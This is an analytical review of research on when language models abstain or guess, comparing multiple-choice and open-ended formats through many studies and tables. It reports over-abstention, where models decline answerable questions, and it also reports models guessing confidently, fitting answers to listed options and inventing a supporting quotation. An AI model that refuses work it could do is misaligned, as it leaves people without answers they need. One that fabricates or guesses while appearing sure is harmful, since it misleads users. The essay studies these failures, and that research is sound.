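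Real classification tasks are probably more like the court cases, because labels used in practice tend to be related. The agricultural study also warns that tests with implausible wrong classes overstate how well models recognise that the right class is missing. Every model in that study chose "None of the above" more often when it was correct than when it wasn't, so the models had some ability to tell the difference. But the two that chose it most, Muse-Glimmer and Ministral, also chose it readily when the right class was on the list.

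### Yes/no questions

An early study, *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024), found that models abstained too little on yes/no questions. It tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on questions that came with a passage of text, mostly from scientific papers. The researchers then removed the passage or replaced it with an unrelated one. All six models abstained less often on yes/no questions than on other kinds.

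The prompt caused much of the problem. For two of the three scientific question sets, it told the models to answer yes/no questions only with "yes" or "no", but also to reply "Unanswerable" when not sure, so an unsure model couldn't follow both instructions. For the third set, PubMedQA, the prompt listed "Unanswerable" as a permitted reply. The next table shows how often four models abstained on yes/no questions without a passage, before and after Wen and colleagues deleted the sentence restricting replies.

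| Model | PubMedQA | BioASQ | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 0% → 84% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 93% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% → 50% | 3% → 56% | 1% → 22% |
| Vicuna 13B | 90% → 83% | 11% → 54% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% → 48% | 36% → 29% | 98% → 43% |

Flan-T5 could abstain even before the change. The change had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5 on all three sets, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was better at combining the two instructions and that the restriction had even kept it from answering.

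The contrast is sharper when the passages are unrelated to the questions. On PubMedQA, where the prompt listed "Unanswerable", all six models abstained on more than 91% of the answerable questions. On BioASQ, where the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no" before mentioning abstention, none of the six ever abstained. The questions in the two datasets also differ, but the result is consistent with Eltahir and colleagues' finding that listing the option matters. The option's wording also matters. When "Maybe" replaced "Unanswerable", Vicuna's abstention rate on PubMedQA without a passage fell from 90% to 9%.

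### True, false or unknown

Listing the option can also make models abstain often on questions that have an answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this abstention inflation in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three models a set of facts and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. Half of the 1,000 problems came from FLD, a collection of computer-generated logic puzzles with nonsense vocabulary, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. Ling and colleagues then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every conclusion was either true or false.

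| Model | FLD accuracy | FLD abstention | FOLIO accuracy | FOLIO abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% → 53.0% | 42.4% | 87.0% → 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 61.9% → 23.2% | 69.4% | 84.2% → 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5% → 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.0% → 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average, the option to abstain lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and models abstained on 34.5% of questions. But adding "Unknown" to four-option questions had little effect. Across tests of science, medicine, general knowledge and logical reading, accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 points, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of the questions in any test.

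Ling and colleagues then varied the third option. Labeling the options with letters changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points, and moving "Unknown" to first or second place changed it by at most 4.1. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked as well as "Unknown". Even random words worked nearly as well. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

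Ling and colleagues conclude that merely adding an option triggers abstention, whatever its wording. But the question in the FLD prompt was still whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", and the FOLIO prompt had a similar line. The random word was therefore the only label left for a conclusion that the model judged to be undetermined, so choosing it was sensible. To test the claim properly, the question would have to be only whether the conclusion is true or false, with "Triangular" listed as a third reply.

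Both datasets include problems whose facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, and the correct label for these is "Unknown". Ling and colleagues left them out of the main test. In a separate test on 600 of them, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the true/false problems. That gives a d′ of about 1.4, so the models could tell the two kinds apart reasonably well. On these datasets, a model that chooses "Unknown" may be asserting, sometimes wrongly, that the conclusion can't be proved or disproved, rather than declining to answer.

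The third option also changes the meaning of "False". With only two options, a model that finds no proof will probably answer "False", often correctly, but with three the same reasoning leads to "Unknown". In an example from Ling and colleagues that fits this pattern, the facts imply that Jack is human and state that Jack is "either a human or a phone", and the conclusion is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. GPT-5.4 nano answered "False" without the third option, but when given it, the model reasoned that the facts don't require Jack to be an iPhone and chose the uncertain label.

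Ling and colleagues read this as correct reasoning followed by a needless abstention, but the model's uncertain label matched its reasoning. The model had shown only that the conclusion needn't be true, not that it is false. The conclusion is false only if "either … or" means that Jack can't be both, and the model hadn't used that reading.

### How many of the abstentions hid a known answer?

Ling and colleagues returned to the problems on which the models had abstained and made them choose between "True" and "False". They got about 66% right. This sounds as if the models knew most of the answers, but a coin would get 50%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

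share correct = k + (1 − k)/2

With 66% correct, k is 2 × 0.66 − 1, or 32%. This is consistent with the models knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. The share ranged from 5% for GPT-5.4 nano on FLD to 67% for the best combination of model and dataset.

Even 32% may be too high, because the models got a follow-up message rather than the original question with one option fewer. The message urged them to pay more attention and stated that the problem "can be reasoned out", which gave them a second attempt and told them that "Unknown" was wrong. The first-round figures allow a rough estimate of k without this help. With "Unknown" as an option, the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. If the option didn't change their other answers, they had been right on about 57% of the problems on which they later abstained, which puts k at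 about 15%.

The same figures show that the abstentions were selective. Without the option to abstain, the models were right on 79% of all problems; when they had it, they were right on about 91% of the problems they still answered. In all six combinations, the model also abstained on no more problems than it would otherwise have had to guess on. A model that guesses between two options gets half of its guesses wrong, so it must have guessed on about twice as many problems as it got wrong. By that estimate, GPT-5.4 nano guessed on 76% of the FLD problems without the option, and it abstained on 69% with it. This result looks more like evidence for genuine uncertainty than against it, although Ling and colleagues cite it as the clearest case against.

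This estimate assumes that errors come from guessing. If a model makes systematic errors, such as answering "False" whenever it finds no proof, neither k nor the number of guesses is reliable. Comparing the results for true and false conclusions would help to detect this, because such a model would recover mostly the false ones when forced to choose.

Three further experiments were meant to show that the models had the right answer but suppressed it:

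- **Self-reports.** Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because the problem was too hard or because it was objectively unanswerable. The models blamed the problem in 94.6% to 100% of cases. But they had just chosen a label that means "undetermined", so blaming the problem was the consistent reply. The self-reports were wrong about the problems, but they don't show that the models concealed an ability.
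- **Reasoning traces.** A second, smaller model read the reasoning and judged which answer it supported. It failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of the traces without the option and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the fall in accuracy. On the problems where the models abstained, though, 40.6% of the traces pointed to the correct answer and 37.4% to the opposite one. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this is no better than an even split.
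- **Layers.** In three versions of OLMo 3 7B, the researchers converted the numbers inside each layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. Adding the option raised the probability of "UNKNOWN" sharply in the last eight of 33 layers. The rise was largest in the instruction-tuned version and tiny in one trained only by reinforcement learning. However, the prompt with the option also told the model when to choose UNKNOWN, so some rise was to be expected. The experiment didn't measure whether the middle layers favoured the correct answer.

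Another of the published examples supports Ling and colleagues better. Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4 nano derived the correct conclusion in five steps. With the option, the model stopped trying to derive a fact it needed because the fact wasn't stated outright, and it chose "Unknown". The option led the model to miss a right answer here, but by cutting its reasoning short rather than by overriding reasoning that had already succeeded.

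The abstentions were also stable. In three more attempts at the problems they had abstained on, the models abstained every time on 66.1%. This rules out random noise as the cause, but a model that abstains on problems it finds hard would be just as consistent. Abstention did rise with the number of steps an FLD problem required, although it could exceed 20% even for problems with one to three steps.

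In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and abstention. On FLD, abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point gained in accuracy. At 26 and 31 billion parameters, the base and instruction-tuned versions abstained about equally often.

The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of the three commercial models. Ling and colleagues used copies run by a partner company, and they warn that these copies perform very differently from the public ones.

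Why the effect did not appear on four-option questions is also unclear. Besides having a different number of options from the true/false problems, these questions came with instructions that never mentioned that an answer might be undetermined, and most of them tested knowledge, where "Unknown" is rarely correct. Testing true/false questions about plain facts, with the same option added, would separate these explanations. The low abstention on four-option questions isn't a sign of good judgement, since GPT-5.4 nano got only about half of the questions right on the logical reading test and abstained on 5.6%.

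### When the right answer is missing from the list

The opposite failure is easiest to see when no option on the list is right. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) took ten-option maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and removed the right option. Models could pick one of the other nine or reply ABSTAIN. The prompt included the scoring rule (4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining) and an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct.

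Kim and Jung first excluded 119 of the 1,237 questions because the answer key was doubtful or another option might be right. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. Its official answer was 1:04, but 15:60 was also an option. The next table shows results for six of the nine models on the remaining 1,118 questions. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly all three times when the right option was listed.

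| Model | Accuracy with the right option listed | Wrong choice after its removal | Wrong choice on questions it had reliably solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Lack of knowledge explains few of these errors, since the error rates hardly fall on questions the models could solve. Two replies from GPT-5 mini show another way these errors can happen. In one, it worked out that a sum was about 1.582, found no such option and picked 1.618 as the closest. In the other, it correctly found that the answer was 3, noted that 3 wasn't among the choices, and picked 6 because that is the answer to a well-known related problem. It treated the missing answer as a flaw in the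 question and tried to guess what the examiner had intended.

The wording of the instruction had a large effect. The next table shows the rate of wrong choices on reliably solved questions under three instructions.

| Instruction | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the expected score | 23.5% | 41.1% | 75.7% | 31.2% |
| Abstain if unsure | 21.5% | 48.2% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
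| Abstain if no choice is correct | 12.8% | 27.6% | 45.5% | 9.1% |

Prompting models to "abstain if unsure" helped little and made GPT-4.1 mini worse. When a model has just calculated an answer that isn't among the choices, it isn't uncertain about that answer, so the condition doesn't apply. "Abstain if no choice is correct" fits this case exactly, and the model can check whether it is true.

Changing the penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points changed the abstention rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. However, these penalties were mild next to the 4-point reward for a correct choice. By the threshold arithmetic in the previous section, answering was worthwhile above 11% confidence with the half-point penalty and above 33% with the two-point penalty. A model that gave its favourite option a 40% chance should have picked it under all the penalties, so the test can't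 show how models respond to severe penalties. Wang and colleagues did test these, and they hardly changed abstention either.

Some models made more wrong choices when they did not reason before replying. When Kim and Jung asked for the answer alone, the rate of wrong choices on reliably solved questions rose from 13.6% to 69.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 27.6% to 58.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. The rate stayed at about 13% for GPT-5 mini, which reasons internally before it replies.

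Checking the list is probably harder outside maths. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option 46.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B 40.3%. Many exam questions effectively ask for the best available answer, and one of the remaining options is always better than the others, even if it is wrong. Kim and Jung caution against a direct comparison with maths, because these questions also had fewer options. They also didn't offer ABSTAIN when the right answer was on the list, so their results can't show how much over-abstention the best instruction caused.

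Two other studies suggest that models tend to choose a plausible wrong answer over "None of the above." *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the right answer from questions about videos and found that six models were almost as confident in a wrong option as they had been in their original choice. In most cases, they gave "None of the above" a probability close to zero. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B chose "None of the above" on only 3.2% of the questions where that was the correct answer, and picked a well-known name on 67.5%.

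### When the model doesn't know the answer either

A model that can't work out the right answer is unlikely to notice when that answer is missing from the list. This may explain why removing it had so little effect in Wilcox and colleagues' test on Arctic research. They asked 194 questions with and without the right answer, three times each. The table shows the results for all eight models. The last column is an estimate from the published averages.

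| Model | Abstention, right answer listed | Abstention, right answer replaced | Accuracy of answers, right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | about 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | about 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | about 60% |
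| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | about 52% |

Of the eight models tested, only Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra abstained detectably more often when the right answer was missing from the list, after correction for multiple comparisons. Their d′ was only about 0.3.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as false, since the right answer was available. By that standard, ChatGPT Astra abstained far too much. But it was right on about 92% of the questions it answered, so it probably abstained mostly where it would have had to guess. ChatGPT Terra answered every question and got about 52% right. Guessing among four answers would succeed a quarter of the time, so Terra may have been able to answer only about 36% without guessing. Astra got 34% of all the questions right, so the two models may have been able to answer a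 similar number without guessing and differed mainly in whether they guessed at the rest.

Some of the official answers may be wrong, because models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

Smaller models also guess on knowledge questions even when they have the option to abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested models on medical multiple-choice questions. When it could abstain, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 42% to 56% of the questions but abstained on fewer than 9%. Phi-4-mini was right on at most 41% and abstained on 1% or less. Qwen3 0.6B abstained on 17% to 37%, but most of its answers were still wrong.

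### Which formats produce too much abstention, and which too little?

Models mostly abstain too little on multiple-choice questions with plausible wrong answers, whether the right answer is missing or the model doesn't know it, although ChatGPT Astra and the Claude models can abstain a great deal on knowledge questions. Models also abstain too little on yes/no questions if the prompt restricts the reply to those two words. The same is probably true of classification when the labels are closely related, so an "uncertain" category there is an unreliable safeguard against confident mistakes.

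Excessive abstention is clearest on logic problems with the options "True", "False" and "Unknown". A model can give "Unknown" as its solution rather than as an abstention, and it does so whenever it fails to find a proof. Still, in Ling and colleagues' test, most abstentions were on problems where the models would otherwise have guessed, so far fewer known answers were lost than the abstention rate suggests.

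An operator can reduce both errors by saying exactly what the option means. For example, "None of these answers is correct" and "I can't work out the answer" could be separate options, each with its own instruction. If a single "Unknown" option covers both, readers can't tell whether a given abstention reflects a flawed answer list, a failed proof or a gap in knowledge.

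## How well does prompting work on open-ended tasks, and is it harder there?

Open-ended tasks have no listed option, such as "Unknown", to show the model that it may decline, but they let it explain what is wrong with the question, which a multiple-choice answer doesn't. Qwen 2.5 32B gave several replies of this kind in tests by Kirichenko and colleagues. When asked when "we" last missed the NCAA tournament, an American college competition, it responded with a question about which team was meant. When asked who the most innovative contemporary inventor is, it replied that this depends on the criteria, then named several people. Such replies are more useful than a bare "I don't know" because the user learns from them what to add or correct.

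A model that writes freely can also invent information missing from the question. In the same tests, OLMo 7B was given a text about a college counsellor advising Betty and James, and was asked which of them wanted to major in a science or technology subject. It chose Betty and supported this with a quotation about her interest in computer science that did not appear in the text.

### How often models abstain without an instruction

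AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, of which 13 are open-ended, six are multiple-choice and one is true/false. To build it, Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 datasets and kept those in which a model should abstain on at least some questions. They also made unanswerable versions of three well-known maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question.

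They sorted the questions into six situations. The last column of the table gives abstention recall for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the 20 models they tested.

| Situation | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
| The answer may have changed since training | What is the audience score of a series' latest season? | 95% |
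| Subjective | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? | 73% |
| The accompanying text lacks a needed detail | Does Betty or James want to major in science? | 69% |
| The user's meaning is unclear | When did "we" last miss the tournament? | 82% |

The 95% score is less reliable than it looks, because the same model scored 74% in that situation on a smaller sample of 100 questions per dataset. The judge is also lenient towards disclaimers about outdated knowledge, which makes it easy for a response to count as an abstention there.

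Average recall over all the datasets ranged from 43% to 71% across the 20 models. Qwen 2.5 32B scored highest, with GPT-4o just behind at 69%. Recall varied far more between datasets than between models. It was almost perfect on a set of questions about unknowable things, and close to zero for some models on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all the patient's details.

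These results are for models that had no instruction to abstain, so a low score doesn't mean that a prompt would fail.

### What a prompt adds

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a long system prompt, adapted from earlier work on refusals. Most of it is general guidance for an assistant, but several lines concern abstention:

- If there is too little evidence for a definite answer, the model should reply "I don't know" and not guess.
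- If a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption, the model should ask for clarification.
- The model can't give personal opinions, and it may mention that its knowledge ends in December 2023.
- The model should choose from a list of answers only if the question is well specified and gives enough information.

The prompt ends by reminding the model that it is "first and foremost" a helpful assistant.

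With this prompt, recall rose for ordinary models and for those trained to reason at length, and precision did not fall significantly. This is good evidence that an instruction can increase abstention on open-ended questions, but weaker evidence that it improves judgement. When many of the questions are unanswerable, precision can fall only slightly even if over-abstention rises a lot. Suppose half the questions are unanswerable, and a prompt raises abstention from 60% to 80% on those and from 3% to 8% on the rest. Over-abstention has more than doubled, but precision falls only from 95% to 91%. The measure of judgement introduced earlier, d′, barely changes, from 2.1 to 2.2.

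The prompt also names most of the situations in the benchmark, so the test can't show how it would work on a kind of fault nobody had anticipated. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves doubt that the prompt improves models' weak reasoning about uncertainty.

Instructions have achieved less in narrower tasks. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial assistant that answers merchants' questions about their online shops. One part of the assistant turns requests into database searches, using a tool that can't filter customers by sex or age. When a merchant wanted a list of male customers between 30 and 50, it searched for customers with the tags "male" and "30-50 years old", found none and reported that there were no such customers.

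The researchers added four reasons for abstaining to the prompt: an ambiguous request, missing input, a missing capability, and a request meant for another part of the system. This raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 70.5%, while training the models on examples that included abstentions raised it to 78.9%. Perfect abstention could have added at most about 12 points, because only 476 of the 4,000 test requests called for it. However, the models may have been unusually hard to prompt because their earlier training for this job had included no examples of abstaining.

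Recent models from the large companies can be just as reluctant to abstain. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. They made two damaged versions of each puzzle, one without a randomly chosen example and one without the example that the most questions seemed to depend on. They prompted models to rely only on the examples and to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't answer.

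Of the 106 damaged puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained or gave no output on two, Gemini 3 Flash on six and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30. The counts fall to zero, two and 21 without the puzzles on which the model had done the same before the damage. Claude's 21 were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they didn't vary with the amount of damage.

Many of the answers may have been justified, though. Removing one example leaves most of a puzzle's questions answerable, and a model might infer a missing word from related forms or recall the published solution. On a Cherokee puzzle, Gemini's share of exactly right answers rose from 70% to 90% after the removal of an example that Gemini, acting as a judge, had labeled essential. The instruction rarely produced abstention, but the experiment doesn't show how often abstention would have been right.

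### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before their final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two of them abstained much less than the ordinary models they were made from, although one might expect reasoning models to notice missing information more often.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
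|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |

The 24% average loss given in the paper's summary is a fall of 24 percentage points, or about 35% of the starting values.

The models often identified the problem in their reasoning but answered anyway. One multiple-choice question asked how fast the top of a ladder slides down a wall, but the researchers had deleted the ladder's length and the speed of its foot. s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the length was missing, tried several lengths in search of one that led to a listed answer, and chose 6√2 metres per second. Giving the judge the reasoning as well as the final answer raised recall but lowered precision, because the models also expressed doubt about questions they could answer.

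The test procedure may account for part of the 24 points. The researchers stopped the reasoning after at most 4,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and then inserted "Final Answer" to start the reply, which cues the model to answer. They did not insert this phrase for ordinary models.

The type of training matters too. Tülu 3 is a family of models with a published version from each training stage. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered average recall by only one or two points. More reasoning didn't always lower recall either. On unanswerable science questions, OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 63% at its low reasoning setting, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

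Later studies found the same weakness without the inserted words. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. Half of the test came from AbstentionBench, and the other half was school maths problems, some of which lacked one necessary number. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if it was.

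The reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others. In four of the six families, the ordinary version was better at abstaining than at answering. Some of this difference between versions is expected, because a model that solves more problems will score higher on answering relative to abstaining even if its abstention stays the same. The chains of thought are more informative, because the models had identified the missing information within about the first quarter and then kept reasoning. When Tsvilodub and colleagues trained models to stop at that point, abstention improved by 14.7% on average.

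They also report that all the reasoning models abstained less well than people did. But the 83 people in that comparison first saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a reply. Some of the human advantage could therefore come from the format.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models a picture and an instruction for a robot, and they were supposed to abstain when the instruction was unsuitable. GPT-5.4 abstained less when only its reasoning level was raised. Abstention rates were low overall, ranging from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

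Prompting did little to make 12 open reasoning models abstain on flawed maths problems in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One added instruction was to answer only if confident and otherwise say "I am not sure". The other was to criticise the problem and, if it was unreasonable, explain the fault. The table shows how often the models abstained on four collections of such problems. The last row is for a program that read the reasoning as the model wrote it and stopped the model when phrases such as "impossible to determine" became too frequent.

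| Method | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 6.75% | 8.95% | 1.12% | 0.50% |
| Answer only if confident | 5.42% | 10.05% | 0.48% | 12.16% |
| Criticise unreasonable problems | 5.67% | 9.61% | 0.96% | 15.48% |
| Program that reads the reasoning | 70.92% | 48.65% | 73.40% | 75.31% |

The program also stopped the model on only 3% to 6% of the sound problems. So the reasoning usually contained enough signs of trouble to separate flawed problems from sound ones, but neither instruction made the models act on those signs. The wording of the instructions may be partly responsible. A model that has filled in a missing number can be confident in the result, and "unreasonable" is an odd description of a problem that lacks a number. But the prompt from Tsvilodub and colleagues did mention missing information, and the reasoning models they tested still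 abstained too little.

### Asking instead of answering

A clarifying question is often the best way to abstain, because the user can supply the missing detail in a few words. Models rarely ask one unless told to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people had marked questions with more than one reading. One example is "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. The models had to answer the questions in one test and say whether each question was ambiguous in another. The table shows six of the models, with d′ calculated from the second and third columns.

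| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | d′ | Asks for clarification when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 0.6 | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 0.2 | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 0.0 | 1.9% |

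Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. It is clear from the last column that they don't show it, and outright refusals were just as rare. But it is too generous to say that they recognise it. GPT-4.1 called three-quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also more than half of the clear ones, and Qwen2.5 14B could hardly tell the two apart. If GPT-4.1 asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would interrupt users on more than half of their clear questions.

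The prompt for the second test probably encouraged this. It counted any question as ambiguous if it could refer to different time periods or contexts, and almost any short question could. A narrower criterion, such as whether the likely readings have different answers, might better separate ambiguous questions from clear ones.

The models asked few clarifying questions partly because the task required them to answer directly. In an appendix run labelled "refuse_if_ambiguous", GPT-4.1 still answered 52.0% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 53.2% in the main run. If the label means that the prompt told models to refuse ambiguous questions, GPT-4.1 can't have refused many of them.

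Supplying Wikipedia passages made most models answer more accurately but ask even fewer clarifying questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking them on ambiguous items fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. A passage that contains one plausible answer seems to make a question look unambiguous, even when a second reading has a different answer. This matters for assistants that search before they reply, since they nearly always have such a passage.

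### The same questions in both formats

Very few studies have put the same questions to the same models with and without answer choices. The closest is *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026), which gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model gpt-oss-120b lists of people's preferences and asked about them. Some of the questions couldn't be answered from the lists, for example because the lists never compared the two items in question, directly or through a chain of other comparisons.

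They asked the unanswerable questions in three ways: open-ended, open-ended with "if known" at the end, and multiple-choice with an option for not having enough information to decide. On the plain open-ended version, the models did far worse than on matching answerable questions, and accuracy was close to zero in several settings. The models usually made an assumption about the missing information. When asked which of two bundles of items a person would prefer, all four nearly always chose the bundle with the person's favourite single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. Few replies mentioned that this was an assumption.

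Giving the models an option to say that the answer was open improved their results on some tasks, and the multiple-choice version helped most. On questions about incomplete rankings, the option helped Gemini spot the unanswerable ones, but Claude also picked "not enough information" when the answer followed from the ranking.

This supports the idea that models abstain more readily when abstention is a listed option. It doesn't show that open-ended questions are inherently harder, because the multiple-choice version both listed possible answers and displayed the option to abstain. A model choosing at random would also pick that option some of the time, but it wouldn't write "this can't be determined" by chance in an open-ended answer.

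Eltahir and colleagues came closer to separating the two changes, although they used only fixed-answer tasks. In one version of their test, models matched five questions about a passage to a shared list of answers that lacked two of the right ones. The instruction allowed the reply "none", but the list didn't include it. Seven of the eight open models answered 87% to 100% of the questions whose answers were missing. When asked the same questions one at a time, with "none of these" among the options, those seven wrongly answered 38% to 56% of them. Matching questions to a shared list was also harder, so the printed option may not explain the whole difference.

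Models may abstain less when given a list of answers with no abstention option than when given no list, because they can use the answers to guess missing information, as s1.1 did with the four listed answers to the ladder problem. In AbstentionBench, with all the context deleted, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of open-ended school maths problems, but on only 70% of the harder maths problems and 53% of the science questions, both of which are multiple-choice. MediQ, where recall was close to zero, is also multiple-choice. The datasets differ in subject and difficulty too, so the format may not be the cause of these differences.

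### Why results from different papers don't settle it

Comparing recall between a multiple-choice paper and an open-ended paper doesn't isolate the effect of format, because at least four other things usually differ too.

Guessing raises accuracy more on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. It gets 55% right on four-option questions, but only about 40% on open-ended questions, where a blind guess almost never succeeds. If it instead abstains whenever it doesn't know the answer, its accuracy drops by 15 points on the four-option questions and hardly at all on the open-ended ones. The same good decision to abstain therefore looks more harmful in a paper that uses multiple-choice questions.

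Multiple-choice tests of abstention normally list abstaining as an option, while open-ended tests may not mention it at all. Comparing the two is therefore partly a comparison of prompts with and without a reminder that the model can abstain.

In open-ended tests, unlike multiple-choice ones, the result depends on what the researchers count as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge counts a reply as an abstention if it acknowledges that a question is ambiguous and then answers each reading. Su and Cardie's categories would class the same reply as an answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses questions from AbstentionBench but counts its own trained model as abstaining only when the reply contains "I don't know" in a set format, so a reply that corrects a false premise, such as "Leopards don't have wings", would count as an answer.

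The reason to abstain often differs between multiple-choice and open-ended tests. Many multiple-choice tests remove the right option, which the model can discover by solving the problem. Many open-ended tests remove information, include an invented premise or leave the user's meaning unclear. A model can handle one of these cases well and another poorly.

Results can differ widely between open-ended studies. Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 82% on AbstentionBench's questions with an unclear meaning, while none of Su and Cardie's ten models asked for clarification on even 5% of the ambiguous AmbigQA questions. Both studies use unclear questions in ordinary English, but some AbstentionBench items, such as "doable computer circle forest", have no sensible reading, whereas most AmbigQA questions have at least one that a model can simply answer. Because results differ this much within one format,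 a gap of 20 or 30 points between formats in separate papers is not informative.

Open-ended tasks are probably harder than multiple-choice ones when the prompt doesn't mention abstaining, because a multiple-choice question that lists an abstain option already prompts the model to consider it. When an open-ended prompt explicitly allows abstention and gives the words for it, there is no good evidence that either format is harder.

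### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could start with about 1,000 pairs of questions that differ in one detail, so that one version is answerable and the other isn't. The pairs should cover missing information, false premises and unclear meaning in known proportions. Every model would get every question under six conditions:

| | No mention of abstaining | Permission in the instruction | Abstention shown as a possible reply |
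|---|---|---|---|
| Answers listed | List of answers only | The same list, with "You may reply 'Cannot be determined'" | The same list, with "Cannot be determined" as an option |
| No list | Question only | Question, with "You may reply 'Cannot be determined'" | Question, ending "Reply with your answer or with 'Cannot be determined'" |

In every condition, the model would put its final reply on the last line, so that one program could read them all. People would also check a sample of the full replies for hedges, corrected premises and clarifying questions missing from the last line. After each abstention, the researchers would ask for a best guess in the same format. This would show how often the model had abstained when it could have answered correctly, and the researchers could subtract the share of correct guesses expected by chance.

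With 1,000 unanswerable questions in each condition, a difference of about five percentage points in recall would be distinguishable from random variation. The researchers would also compare over-abstention and d′, to separate a model's readiness to abstain from its ability to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

If recall is lower without a list in the first column but the same in the third, the printed option explains the difference, and an operator can get the same benefit by adding one line to an open-ended prompt. If a gap in d′ remains in the third column, the list itself affects how well models judge when to abstain, and a better instruction is unlikely to close that gap. The top-left condition would show whether a list without an abstention option is the worst of the six conditions, as the ladder problem suggests.

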